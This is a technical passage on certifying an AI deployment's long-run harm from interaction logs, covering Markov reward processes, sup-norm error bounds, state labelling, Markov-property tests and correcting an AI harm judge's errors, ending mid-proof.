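# Certifying a deployed policy's long-run harm from its logs: sup-norm confidence bounds and their limits

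## What a log of interactions can be asked to certify

Policy evaluation is the problem of estimating, from records of a decision rule in operation, how well the rule performs over the long run. Most of its theory comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn to act from rewards. Organisations that run AI models, called deployers here, now face the same problem. A deployer keeps a log of the situations its model encountered, what happened next, and whether any harm resulted. It wants to know how much harm the model will do if it keeps running unchanged, and how sure it can be of the answer.

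Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, ask a similar question about AI agents that are due for a change, such as a stricter safety gate. They start from logs because the deployer already has them, whereas a live trial exposes users to the risk being assessed. Outsiders can seldom use logs. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), for example, found no public source with complete data on how often AI systems encourage self-harm, or fail to discourage it, in conversations where users seek support.

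Deployers tend to publish rates from their logs. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The company warned that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers a lot. Even a perfectly measured rate would not show where a conversation goes from a given point. Assessing long-run harm requires a model of how one step leads to the next.

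### A policy as a Markov reward process

A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Here it is usually an AI model together with its settings. Khamaru, Xia and colleagues (2022) explain in *Instance-Dependent Confidence and Early Stopping for Reinforcement Learning* that fixing the policy removes the choice of action from the description and leaves a Markov reward process. This process consists of a set of states, the probabilities of moving from each state to each possible next state, and an expected reward for each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current one. This is a strong assumption for a conversation, though *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) already fits Markov chains to traces of AI agents.

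Here the reward measures harm, so lower is better. The deployer must assign a harm score to each step of the log. Zhao and colleagues studied a gate that stops risky episodes, and found that when a log lacked per-step harm, the upper bound on harm they could certify rose by as much as 2.5 times, because they could not tell whether the harm came before the gate stopped the episode.

A process with three states will serve as the running example. The numbers are invented.

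| State | Harm score | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 0 | risky step with probability 0.01, otherwise ordinary work |
| Risky step | 0 | harm with probability 0.1, otherwise ordinary work |
| Harm | 1 | ordinary work |

The value V(s) of a state s is the expected discounted sum of the harm scores from that state on:

V(s) = E[ r(s₀) + γ·r(s₁) + γ²·r(s₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s,

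where r is the harm score and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the weight of each further step. Quite different things fit this template. Pananjady and Wainwright (2020), in *Instance-dependent ℓ∞-bounds for policy evaluation in tabular reinforcement learning*, mention the probability that a power grid fails, the taxi times of flights at an airport and the worth of a position in the game of Go.

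Discounting is more naturally read as a chance of stopping, as Lobel and Parr (2024) recall in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. At every step the process stops for good with probability 1−γ, and V is the expected total harm before it stops. Later harm gets less weight because the process may stop before it occurs, not because it is any better than harm today. The average length of a run, 1/(1−γ), is called the effective horizon, and it is ten steps for the example's γ of 0.9. The deployer has to choose this horizon, and the choice matters. In the example, moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the value of ordinary work about twelvefold.

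Nobody needs to add up the infinite sum. The value of a state equals its own harm score plus γ times the expected value of the next state. With the probabilities in a matrix P, one row per state, this is the Bellman equation:

V = r + γPV.

Write w, k and h for the values of ordinary work, the risky step and harm. The equation then becomes three lines:

w = 0.9 × (0.99w + 0.01k)

k = 0.9 × (0.9w + 0.1h)

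h = 1 + 0.9w

The first line gives 0.109w = 0.009k, so k is about 12.11w. Substituting the third line into the second gives k = 0.09 + 0.891w. Equating the two expressions for k gives 11.22w = 0.09, so w ≈ 0.0080, k ≈ 0.0971 and h ≈ 1.0072. The expected harm is about 0.008 units for a run that starts in ordinary work and twelve times as much for a run that starts at a risky step.

### Why a bound for every starting state

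Over a long run, 1,000 of every 1,011 steps in this process are ordinary work, ten are risky and one is harmful. The average value under those weights is 0.0099. An auditor who saw only this average would learn almost nothing about a person whose session has just reached a risky step.

Real usage is uneven in this way too. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) rated 1.5 million Claude conversations for their potential to distort users' beliefs, judgements or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort a user's picture of reality. Rates were substantially higher in personal domains such as relationships and lifestyle, and they mostly rose with aggravating conditions such as the user's vulnerability, which was severe in roughly one interaction in 300. The ratings measure potential rather than actual harm, but they still show that where a conversation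 starts matters.

Hence the sup-norm error, the largest absolute error of the estimated value over all states:

‖V̂ − V‖∞ = max over s of |V̂(s) − V(s)|,

where V̂ is the estimate. If this error is at most ε, then V(s) ≤ V̂(s) + ε wherever a session starts. It also holds for a session already under way, since in a Markov process any state along the route is as good a starting point as the first.

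The drawback is that a single ε has to cover all states. An ε of 0.01 would be excellent for the harm state, whose value is about 1, but poor for ordinary work, whose value is below 0.01. The state with the least data tends to determine ε for all states.

### The form of a certificate

A certificate is a statement that, if certain listed assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the log, the long-run harm V(s) is at most L(s) for every state s in a named set. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, give a log-based guarantee of this form that covers every state at once under numbered assumptions. In the running example, if the estimates were exactly right and the deployer had established an ε of 0.01, the certified upper bounds on harm would be 0.018 from ordinary work, 0.107 from a risky step and 1.017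 from the harm state.

The deployer must be able to compute ε from the log. Khamaru and colleagues point out that most earlier guarantees fitted to the particular process can't be computed this way, because their formulas contain the true transition probabilities, which the deployer doesn't know. Pananjady and Wainwright supply one of the exceptions, a data-dependent bound. The deployer calculates a statistic from the data, and if it falls below the tolerance, the estimate is within that tolerance with probability at least 1−δ.

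δ bounds the error rate of the certification procedure. If the deployer could collect many logs from the same unchanged process and issue a certificate from each, at most a fraction δ of the certificates would be false. δ is not the probability that a particular certificate is false given its log, because calculating that would require a prior belief about the process. It is also not the chance of harm, which is captured by L, so a certificate with a tiny δ can correctly report that a policy is very harmful.

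A deployer who certifies a hundred policies at δ = 0.05 should expect up to five false certificates on average, and collecting data until the bound passes raises the chance of a false certificate above the stated δ. A guarantee "for every state" must also hold for all states jointly. With 1,000 states and a separate 95% interval for each, up to 50 intervals would miss the true value on average, and the states that look safest would be suspect because their harm may have been underestimated.

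None of this protects against a false assumption. If the deployer swapped the model halfway through the log, the procedure may produce a wrong certificate every time, whatever the value of δ.

### Where the data come from

The theory is cleanest under generative sampling, where every state yields N independent next states and harm scores. Pananjady and Wainwright work in this setting and call it stylized. It assumes a simulator that can be started in any state as often as needed. With N = 1,000 in the running example, the deployer would see 1,000 transitions each from ordinary work, the risky step and harm.

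Deployers can do something partly like generative sampling. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, keep the opening of an old conversation and have a new model regenerate the next response. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations, and their forecasts of the rate of undesired behaviour were off by a factor of 1.5 at the median. However, the saved openings cover only situations that past users brought about, and the method regenerates one model response but not the user's reply, so it samples only half a transition. OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

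Independent episodes are a more common kind of data. An episode is one recorded run of a task from start to end, and Zhao and colleagues use it as the sampling unit when calculating how many reruns a decision needs. The steps within an episode depend on one another, but one episode's total harm may well be independent of the next episode's. Averaging these totals estimates the expected harm from the usual starting point without a Markov assumption, but it doesn't directly estimate the expected harm from states where episodes never begin.

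The last case is the single log, one continuous run in which the policy's own actions determine which states it visits. In the running example, a log of 3,000 transitions would contain about 2,967 that start in ordinary work, 30 that start in risky steps and three that start in harm. Generative sampling with N = 1,000 also uses 3,000 draws, but takes 1,000 from each state. The steps in a log are also not independent, because each step of an agent's trace builds on the context before it. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) notes that this violates the independence that standard bounds require.

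### From errors in the model to errors in the value

Whatever the source of the data, the deployer's estimated harm scores r̂ and estimated transition probabilities P̂ are both somewhat wrong. A perturbation inequality called the simulation lemma bounds the resulting error in V.

Suppose every harm score is off by at most e, and every row of P̂ is off by at most t in total variation, meaning that no set of next states has its probability wrong by more than t. (Many papers use the L1 distance between rows, which is twice as large.) Let the span of V be its largest value minus its smallest. Then

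‖V̂ − V‖∞ ≤ (e + γ · t · span(V)) / (1−γ).

The proof takes a few lines. Subtract the Bellman equation for V from the one for V̂ and regroup:

V̂ − V = (r̂ − r) + γ(P̂ − P)V + γP̂(V̂ − V).

The first term is at most e in any state. The second is at most γ·t·span(V), because turning one row into the other moves at most t of probability between next states, and each unit moved changes the expected value by at most span(V). The third is γ times an average of the errors we are bounding, so it is at most γx, where x is the largest error. Together these give x ≤ e + γ·t·span(V) + γx, and solving for x gives the inequality. Regrouping the terms with V̂ in the second and P in the third replaces span(V) with span(V̂). That version is the useful one for a certificate because the deployer knows V̂.

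Many statements of the lemma are looser. For example, *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) uses the largest possible value in place of the span. *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (2023) uses the span as the constant that goes with total variation, then bounds it by the span of the rewards divided by 1−γ. In the running example that bound is 10, while the actual span is 0.9992, because harm lasts one step and work then resumes. With t = 0.01 and exact harm scores, the inequality allows an error of 0.090 with the actual span and 0.90 with the bound.

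Lobel and Parr attack a different weakness. The recursion in the proof lets the estimate misplace a fresh t of probability at every step, which soon adds up to more probability than there is. At t = 0.2 the crude form allows an error of 18 in a quantity that can never exceed 10. They track instead how much the two processes still overlap, at least (1−t)ⁿ after n steps, and for harm scores between 0 and 1 they obtain

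‖V̂ − V‖∞ ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−e) / (1 − γ(1−t)).

This bound is 6.4 at t = 0.2, and a two-state process attains it exactly. At t = 0.01 it is 0.83, barely better than the crude bound of 0.90. When harm is brief, knowing the span helps far more than using the sharper recursion.

How pessimistic the error bound of 0.090 is depends on which error of size 0.01 the estimate contains. The estimated value of ordinary work is 0.008. If the deployer had estimated the chance of going from work to a risky step as 0.01 and the true chance were 0.02, the true value would be 0.0159, an error of only 0.008. If the estimate had instead missed a direct route from ordinary work to harm, with probability 0.01, the true value would be 0.0963, and the error of 0.088 would be close to the bound.

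Small errors in the harm scores matter just as much. If a grader wrongly marks one ordinary step in a thousand as harm, then e = 0.001, and the inequality allows an error of 0.01 from this alone. In the example, the estimate for ordinary work rises by 0.0099, which more than doubles it.

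## Turning the log into states, transitions and harm scores

A raw log holds messages, tool calls, error codes and timestamps. To turn these into states, transitions and harm scores, the deployer has to decide what counts as a step, which steps are alike and which of them did harm. The confidence bounds don't account for mistakes in these decisions, and a bad decision can distort the estimate more than a shortage of data would.

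### From records to counts

The first choice is what counts as a step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company that lasted 22 minutes and 98 agent actions but changed the outside world only twice, when the agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong colleague. The run has 98 steps if a step is an action and two if it is an external change. Either definition can work, as long as the deployer can say which step a harm belongs to. The choice also determines what γ means. If a conversational turn contains five tool calls, a γ of 0.9 per turn corresponds to about 0.979 per call, so a deployer who shortens the step from a turn to a call but keeps γ at 0.9 also shortens the horizon.

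Each step then needs a label, called the recorded state. In *ProbGuard* (2025), by Wang, Wei and colleagues, experts choose a set of yes-or-no questions about safety, and the state is the list of answers. One of the paper's examples is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The label must include how long the agent has been away, as well as its location and whether the stove is on, because the danger depends on the elapsed time. *ATLAS* (2026) instead uses a language model to guide the grouping of steps, then learns a probabilistic automaton from the grouped traces.

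Once the states are labeled, the estimated probability of moving from state i to state j is the number of recorded moves from i to j divided by the number of recorded moves out of i. In ProbGuard's kitchen example, 31 of 184 moves out of "stove off, agent in kitchen" led to "stove on", which gives an estimate of 16.85%. Pooling the counts assumes that the probabilities stayed the same throughout the log.

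States with few visits are hard to estimate, but dropping them can remove harm from the model. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), which draws a Markov chain of agents' tool calls, keeps only source states with at least 20 visits. That is reasonable for a picture of typical behaviour, but the running example's log of 3,000 transitions has about three visits to the harm state, so the same rule would delete it. A deployer who can't estimate a state should either merge it with another or disclose that the certificate doesn't cover it.

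Each state also needs a harm score, which is the average of the harm scores of its steps. A rule, a person or another AI model can score the steps.

The deployer next chooses between a discount factor and an end state. If runs have a natural end, the deployer can add an end state with a harm score of zero and set γ to 1. The value of a state is then the expected total harm in the rest of the run, which is finite if the harm scores are bounded and runs have a finite expected length. Chat sessions have no such end if users can leave and resume them at any time, so a γ below 1 is simpler for them.

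Some records break off early, and the deployer has to distinguish runs that ended from runs that were still going when recording stopped. A run that ended does no more harm, so its ending should be counted as a transition to the end state. If only the recording stopped, the next state is unknown, so the last recorded step should add nothing to the transition counts. In the running example, suppose recording stops with probability 0.05 after each step. Counting every stop as a harmless end effectively lowers γ from 0.9 to 0.855, and the estimate for ordinary work falls from 0.0080 to 0.0050.

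Leaving out the last step is correct only if the cut was unrelated to what was about to happen. If users tend to leave just before things go wrong, the harmful transitions are missing, and we can't detect this from the remaining counts. Logs can also mislabel how a run ended. Wang, Wen and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of a hand-built agent system and found that the model provider's content filter had crashed 26 of them. After each crash, the surrounding software issued a final answer that no agent had written. A script that looks for a final answer would have recorded these runs as finished.

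### Few states or many

Using few states gives each one plenty of data but hides differences within it. If we merge ordinary work and the risky step of the running example into one state, about one in 1,010 steps in that state leads to harm, and its value is 0.0089. That is close to the true value of 0.0080 for ordinary work but far below the true value of 0.0971 for a risky step. The merger alone causes this error of 0.088 for the risky step.

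Duan and Wainwright (2022), in *Policy evaluation from a single path*, split the total error into estimation error and approximation error. Estimation error comes from having finite data, so a longer log reduces it. Approximation error would remain even with unlimited data, and it doesn't depend on how the data were gathered. They also found that when the approximation error is large, the dependence between steps of a single log makes the estimation error worse.

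Merging states introduces no error when they have the same harm score and the same probability of moving to each merged group. If they differ slightly, the simulation lemma bounds the error, but the deployer needs to know how much they differ, which can't be determined from the merged counts.

Using many states leaves less data for each one. Each yes-or-no question added to the label can double the number of states, so ten questions allow 1,024. A log of 100,000 steps then has fewer than 100 visits per state on average, and because usage is uneven, many states will have none. Splitting a rare state in two can therefore increase ε for every state.

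It therefore makes sense to split states only where the split changes future harm. The label should include a conversation's topic if harm is more likely on some topics. Otherwise, including it only leaves fewer observed transitions per state. The deployer should also choose the labels using one part of the log and count transitions in another. Labels tuned to a set of transitions fit its chance patterns, and a bound derived for fixed labels doesn't account for this overfitting.

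### TraceToChain, a worked pipeline

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* automates most of these decisions in a pipeline called TraceToChain, which models an agent's run as an absorbing Markov chain. Such a chain has end states that it never leaves, in this case success and failure.

The pipeline first turns each step into a list of numbers. These can encode simple facts, such as the type of tool, an error code or whether the step is a retry, or they can come from a model that converts text into vectors. A clustering algorithm then groups similar steps. It starts with every step in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters. The pipeline picks the number of clusters, m, that gives the highest silhouette score, which measures how much closer steps are to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster.

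This procedure groups steps that look alike, but steps in the same group can lead to different amounts of future harm. For example, a command that deletes a temporary folder and one that deletes a customer's records may have the same tool type and error code. For a harm certificate, choosing features that relate to a step's consequences matters more than getting a good silhouette score.

TraceToChain then estimates the transition probabilities from smoothed counts:

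P̂(i, j) = (c(i, j) + 1) / (c(i) + m + 2),

where c(i, j) is the number of moves from i to j and c(i) is the number of moves out of i. The m + 2 possible destinations are the clusters and the two end states. Adding one to each count prevents the estimate from ruling out a move just because it is missing from the log.

Smoothing can strongly affect the estimate when harm is rare. In the running example, a log of 3,000 transitions whose counts match their expected values gives an unsmoothed estimate of 0.0081 for ordinary work. Adding one to every count, over the example's three destinations, raises the estimate to 0.0161, because the smoothed chain lets ordinary work lead directly to harm and lets one harm follow another. ProbGuard adds its constant only to transitions that experts consider possible, which would give 0.0105 with a constant of one. Smoothing is not always conservative, since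 it lowers the estimated risk for a state that nearly always leads to harm.

TraceToChain next tests whether one step of memory is enough. It uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC) to compare the ordinary, first-order chain with a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the last two states. A model's AIC improves as it fits the data better and worsens with each free parameter. With five clusters, the first-order chain has 30 free probabilities and the second-order chain about 150, so the second-order chain has the better AIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 120. Memory that affects only a few steps will rarely raise it that much.

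A second check uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare how long successful runs took with the distribution of success times in the fitted chain. The pipeline accepts the chain only if it passes both checks. On 15 sets of traces simulated from a second-order chain, AIC rejected the fitted chain every time, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test never did. The simulated traces had strong memory, so these results are little evidence of how the checks perform when memory is weaker.

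The main experiment covers seven "frameworks" named after real agent designs such as ReAct and Reflexion. For each one, the researchers generated 400 traces, fitted a chain to 200 and compared it with the other 200. They measured each framework's largest gap between the fitted and observed probabilities of success by a given step. The median of these seven gaps was 0.048 and the maximum was 0.053. With 200 test runs, an observed proportion near one half has a standard error of about 0.035, so the fit was about as good as a test of this size could show. But an error of 0.053 in a probability of harm would be more than six times the value of ordinary work in the running example.

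The more serious limit is that the traces were synthetic. They came from true absorbing chains with noise added to the features, so the experiment shows that the pipeline can recover a Markov chain when there is one, but not that real agents behave like one. The paper leaves raw traces from SWE-bench (software repair) and τ-bench (customer service with tools) for later work, because those traces first need stable definitions of step features.

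TraceToChain also reports 95% intervals for its probabilities, which are sometimes wide. In the ReAct example, the chance of moving from a retry straight to success is 0.034, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.092. The pipeline computes one set of intervals from a Bayesian posterior and another from a bootstrap, which refits the chain to runs redrawn from the log. The posterior intervals depend on the prior, and the bootstrap intervals are justified only in the limit of many runs. Both sets cover each probability separately, so neither gives a certificate what it needs, which is a bound that holds for all the probabilities at once at the actual sample size.

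### When the log leaves out a variable

Suppose 1% of sessions have a hidden fault, such as a corrupted memory file. Faulty sessions cause harm at a rate of 0.1 per step, and the others cause none. All sessions are equally long, and the log records the same state at every step. The pooled harm rate is 0.001 per step, so with γ = 0.9 the estimated value is 0.001/(1 − 0.9) = 0.01 for every session. The true value is 1 for a faulty session and 0 for any other.

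Adding sessions to the log would shrink the computed ε towards zero but leave the real error for a faulty session at 0.99. A user in such a session would face a hundred times the certified harm.

Grouping states preserves the average, since 1% of 1 is 0.01. Chaudhari, da Silva and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Abstract Reward Processes*. However the states of a process are grouped, a chain built from the pooled transition probabilities and rewards has exactly the same expected total reward per episode as the original process, provided the data come from the policy under evaluation and there is no discounting. The totals match because the expected number of visits to each group is the same in both. With discounting, they still match if the deployer weights a transition at step t by γᵗ when counting.

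The same holds for a long log in the merged version of the running example. The average value over all steps is still 0.0099, because it always equals the average harm per step divided by 1−γ. So a deployer with poor labels can still estimate the average harm, but the claim about every state fails.

Better labels can recover part of it. In the example, one harm proves that the session is faulty and raises its expected future harm from 0.01 to 1, so the deployer should record whether the session has already done harm. Recording the session's length also helps, because 20 harmless steps reduce the chance of a fault from 1% to about 0.12%. At the first step, however, no label built from this log can distinguish a faulty session from any other, so a certificate that covers "every state" covers only every recorded state.

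### What a model carries along in its context

A language model has a large hidden variable of this kind, because everything earlier in the session can influence its next output. Using the entire context as the state would solve the problem in principle, but hardly any two sessions share a context, so nearly every state would be visited only once. Any practical state label therefore discards most of the context, and the discarded part matters if it affects later errors.

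In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's earlier errors make new ones more likely. They gave models a table that assigned a number to each word and asked them to keep a running sum over many turns. They then edited the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured how often the model updated the sum correctly at turn 100. An update counted as correct if it was right relative to the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so old mistakes didn't automatically produce new ones. Accuracy still fell as the share of earlier errors rose, even for models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect when the history was clean.

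The Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which reason at length before answering, were an exception. Their accuracy held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. That is encouraging because most leading models now reason this way, but the result covers only one model family on an arithmetic task. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that reasoning models start fewer self-checks when their context contains extra material. Prompting a model to recheck the same partial reasoning also worked better with a short context than with a long one. Reasoning models may therefore be unaffected by their earlier arithmetic errors and still depend on the context in other ways.

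Wang, An and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence for agents in *The Cost of Failure*. They tested Qwen3-8B, a small model by current standards, in ALFWorld, a simulated household. They paused runs, inserted either failed actions with their error messages or neutral text of the same length, and then continued from the same situation with the same number of actions left. One failed turn lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, and three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8. The failed turns lowered it by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than the neutral text did. A label that describes only the household would be the same in all these branches, even though their chances of success differ.

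The gap was much larger in ordinary runs, where the agent succeeded 40.1% of the time when the history contained no error text and 6.7% when error text made up at least 40% of it. Part of this gap probably reflects hard tasks, which cause both errors and failures. For improving the agent, it matters whether earlier errors cause later failures or are only a sign of a hard task. For certification it doesn't, because the errors help predict what comes next in either case, so a state label that omits them isn't Markov.

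The effect can also go the other way. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 613 pairs of earlier and later errors in agent runs. The agents recovered by themselves from 56.8% of the later errors overall, but from 76.0% when both errors were of the same type. A deployer therefore can't assume that ignoring memory always biases the estimate in the same direction.

The memory can also be long. Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed agent runs and found that the original fault typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, with a median gap of 67% of the run between the fault and the visible failure. Adding the last two or three steps to the state label would miss most of that gap. A marker that stays on for the rest of the session, such as "an action has failed" or "the agent has changed an account", covers the gap with far fewer states.

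### Testing the Markov property

A deployer can check whether earlier states add anything to a prediction made from the current one. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) develops a test for this that also works when a state consists of many variables. A forward model predicts the next state from the current one, a backward model predicts the previous state from the current one, and the test multiplies their prediction errors. If the process is Markov, the two errors are unrelated, so their product should average close to zero. In theory, this holds even if only one of the models is accurate. The test repeats the calculation for many transformations of the data and for longer gaps in time, then compares the largest result with a simulated threshold.

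If the test rejects, the deployer can add the previous step to the label and test again, repeating this until the test no longer rejects. Shi and colleagues did this with eight weeks of hourly data on glucose, meals, exercise and insulin from six people with diabetes. The p-values with one, two, three and four hours of history were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068, so with a threshold of 0.01 the procedure stopped at four hours. A p-value of 0.068 is not strong evidence that four hours are enough, and with a threshold of 0.1 the procedure would have continued.

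They also simulated a problem in which adding more history to the state never makes it Markov. A tiger sits behind one of two doors, and the player hears hints about its location that are right 70% of the time. At the 10% significance level, the test rejected the Markov property well over half the time in almost every setting. When they added the tiger's true position to the state, the rejection rate fell to about 10%.

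A rejection shows that the labels need work, but a pass proves much less. In the example with the hidden fault, a log of 50 sessions has a 61% chance of containing no faulty session, and no test could then detect the fault from that log. With 1,000 sessions of 100 steps each, about ten harms would directly follow another harm, compared with 0.1 if harms were independent, which is easy to detect. But the test has to use the harm scores. The example has only one recorded state, so the sequence of labels never varies and passes any test.

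The theory behind the test is also asymptotic. The test's false rejection rate approaches the chosen level as the log grows, but the theory doesn't guarantee that rate for a log of a given size. It also gives no guarantee on how often the test misses a violation. The deployer therefore can't count a passed test towards the certificate's δ.

Some hidden variables cannot be detected by any test. For example, a fault might have no effect and leave no trace until it does harm at the last step of a session. The recorded process can then be exactly Markov, and its values are correct averages given everything in the log, but the faulty sessions are still far more dangerous than the certificate indicates.

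The size of a violation of the Markov property is more useful than a p-value. The deployer can estimate the transition probabilities separately for sessions with and without earlier errors. If the two sets of probabilities differ by at most t in total variation, the deployer can use the simulation lemma to convert t into an extra allowance in ε. This allowance covers only the histories the deployer compared.

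### When the harm judge is wrong

A deployer with millions of steps can't have people score them all, so an AI model usually acts as the judge. For harm that either occurs or doesn't, let f be the share of harmless steps that the judge flags and q the share of harmful steps that it misses. If these rates are the same in every state, the judged score is f + (1−f−q)·r instead of r. The value is linear in the harm scores, so the judged value is

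Ṽ = f / (1−γ) + (1−f−q)·V.

False alarms add the same amount to every state's value, and missed harms scale the value down. The table shows the running example for a judge that misses 30% of harms and flags 0.1% of harmless steps, which adds 0.01 to every state's value.

| State | True value | Judged value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 0.0080 | 0.0156 |
| Risky step | 0.0971 | 0.0779 |
| Harm | 1.0072 | 0.7140 |

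The judge's errors make ordinary work look twice as harmful as it is and the risky step look 20% less harmful than it is. This hides much of the difference the deployer wanted to find between states.

If f and q are known, the deployer can solve the equation for V, but an error of only 0.0002 in f moves the corrected value by almost 0.003, more than a third of the true value of ordinary work. The rates also probably differ between states. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the individual steps of agents, found that on the longest quarter of runs the models' ability to locate the first error fell more than their accuracy on single steps. The models also overlooked small factual errors and policy violations buried in long texts. A correction that uses one average error rate would leave errors in states that mostly occur late in long sessions.

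Having people label a sample of steps removes the need to assume equal rates. For each state, the deployer draws steps at random, has people score them, and averages the difference between the human score and the judge's score. Adding this average difference to the judge's average over all steps in that state gives an unbiased estimate of the harm score, whatever pattern the judge's errors follow. The sample has to be random because other sources, such as user complaints, can over-represent the harms that people notice.

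Plain random sampling is wasteful when harm is rare. To measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, people would need to check about 100,000 steps. It takes less work to check every flagged step and only a sample of the rest, weighting each checked step by the inverse of its chance of selection. In a million steps of ordinary work, a judge with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% flags about 1,000, and reviewing them all removes the false alarms.

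The missed harms are among the other 999,000 steps. If people check 10,000 of those and find no harm, the rate of missed harm could still be as high as 0.0003 per step at 95% confidence, or 0.003 in value. The certificate should include this uncertainty in the error e in the harm scores, with its own share of δ. Rare states need their own samples because the bound has to hold for them too.

The human scores then determine what counts as harm in the certificate, so the deployer should publish the reviewers' instructions and how often the reviewers disagreed. If a model assigned the state labels, reviewers should check those too. Labeling a risky step as ordinary work distorts the transition counts, and correcting the harm scores does not fix them.

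## Computing the value estimate and its error bound

Suppose the deployer has fixed the states and harm scores, and a simulator draws N independent next states from each of the D states. The deployer must use these draws to estimate V and bound the estimate's error.

### The plug-in estimate

The plug-in estimate treats the averages in the data as if they were the truth. Row s of P̂ holds the share of the N draws from state s that went to each next state, and r̂(s) is the average of the N harm scores from s. Together they describe an estimated Markov reward process, and V̂ is the value of that process:

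V̂ = r̂ + γP̂V̂, which gives V̂ = Ĝr̂ with Ĝ = (I − γP̂)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists, because it equals the sum I + γP̂ + γ²P̂² + …, which converges when γ is below 1. This sum also explains what Ĝ means. Its entry in row s and column j is the expected discounted number of visits to state j in a run that starts in s, so every row adds up to 1/(1−γ).

In the running example, suppose the deployer draws 10,000 next states from each of the three states, and the observed frequencies happen to equal the true probabilities. Then 100 of the draws from ordinary work lead to a risky step, and 1,000 of those from a risky step lead to harm. With γ = 0.9, Ĝ is as follows.

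| Starting state | Visits to ordinary work | Visits to risky step | Visits to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 9.903 | 0.089 | 0.008 |
| Risky step | 8.823 | 1.079 | 0.097 |
| Harm | 8.913 | 0.080 | 1.007 |

Only the harm state has a nonzero harm score, and that score is 1, so the last column is V̂. V̂ matches the true values because the example uses convenient frequencies. In a real sample, the count of 100 risky steps would typically be off by about ten. With 110, the estimate for ordinary work would be 0.0088 instead of 0.0080.

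Solving the D linear equations for V̂ by elimination takes on the order of D³ operations, which a laptop can do easily for a few thousand states. With more states, the deployer can start from V̂ = 0 and repeatedly replace V̂ by r̂ + γP̂V̂. Each pass multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 and harm scores between 0 and 1, 153 passes bring the error below one millionth.

Standard confidence intervals for averages don't directly give an error bound for V̂, because V̂ depends on P̂ through a matrix inverse and so is not an average of independent numbers.

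### A bound computed from the data

Pananjady and Wainwright solve this problem in part (a) of their Theorem 1. There are constants c₁ and c₂, the same for every Markov reward process, such that if

N ≥ c₁ · γ² · log(8D/δ) / (1−γ)²,

then with probability at least 1−δ

‖V̂ − V‖∞ ≤ c₂ · { √(log(8D/δ)/N) · [ γ‖Ĝσ̂(V̂)‖∞ + ρ/(1−γ) ] + (log(8D/δ)/N) · γ·span(V̂)/(1−γ) }.

All logarithms here are natural. The factor log(8D/δ) comes from requiring the bound to hold for all D states at once, and it grows slowly with D. At δ = 0.05, going from three states to 3,000 raises it from 6.2 to 13.1.

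The vector σ̂(V̂) measures how uncertain the next step is. For each state, the deployer looks up the estimated value of each of the N sampled next states and takes the standard deviation of these N numbers. In the example this gives 0.0089 for ordinary work, 0.2998 for a risky step and 0 for harm, which always leads back to ordinary work. Multiplying by Ĝ adds up the standard deviations along the expected route. For a run from ordinary work, the sum is

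9.903 × 0.0089 + 0.089 × 0.2998 ≈ 0.0878 + 0.0267 = 0.1145.

Ordinary work contributes most of the total because the run spends nearly all its time there, even though a single step of it is far more predictable than a risky step. The total is 0.4018 for runs that start from a risky step and 0.1031 for runs that start from harm, so the largest total, ‖Ĝσ̂(V̂)‖∞, is 0.4018.

The number ρ measures the noise in the harm scores. Pananjady and Wainwright assume that the scores drawn in a state are sub-Gaussian, meaning that large deviations from the mean are no more likely than under a normal distribution of comparable spread. ρ is the largest such spread over the states. Scores between 0 and 1 always satisfy this assumption with ρ = 1/2. If the harm score is a known function of the state, as in the example, ρ is zero. The bound includes a division by 1−γ because a wrong score can count again at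 every step of the horizon.

The last term contains the span of V̂ and shrinks like 1/N, faster than the others. It accounts for next states so rare that the sample may have missed them, in which case σ̂ does not reflect them.

The deployer must know or bound ρ, but every other quantity inside the braces comes from the data. Part (b) of the theorem gives the same bound with the true P and V in place of the estimates, so it is useful for predicting how much data an evaluation will need, but not for computing a certificate.

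### Why the bound holds

The proof starts from the identity behind the simulation lemma:

V̂ − V = (r̂ − r) + γ(P̂ − P)V + γP̂(V̂ − V).

Instead of bounding the last term, Pananjady and Wainwright move it to the left-hand side and multiply by Ĝ, which loses nothing:

V̂ − V = Ĝ(r̂ − r) + γĜ(P̂ − P)V.

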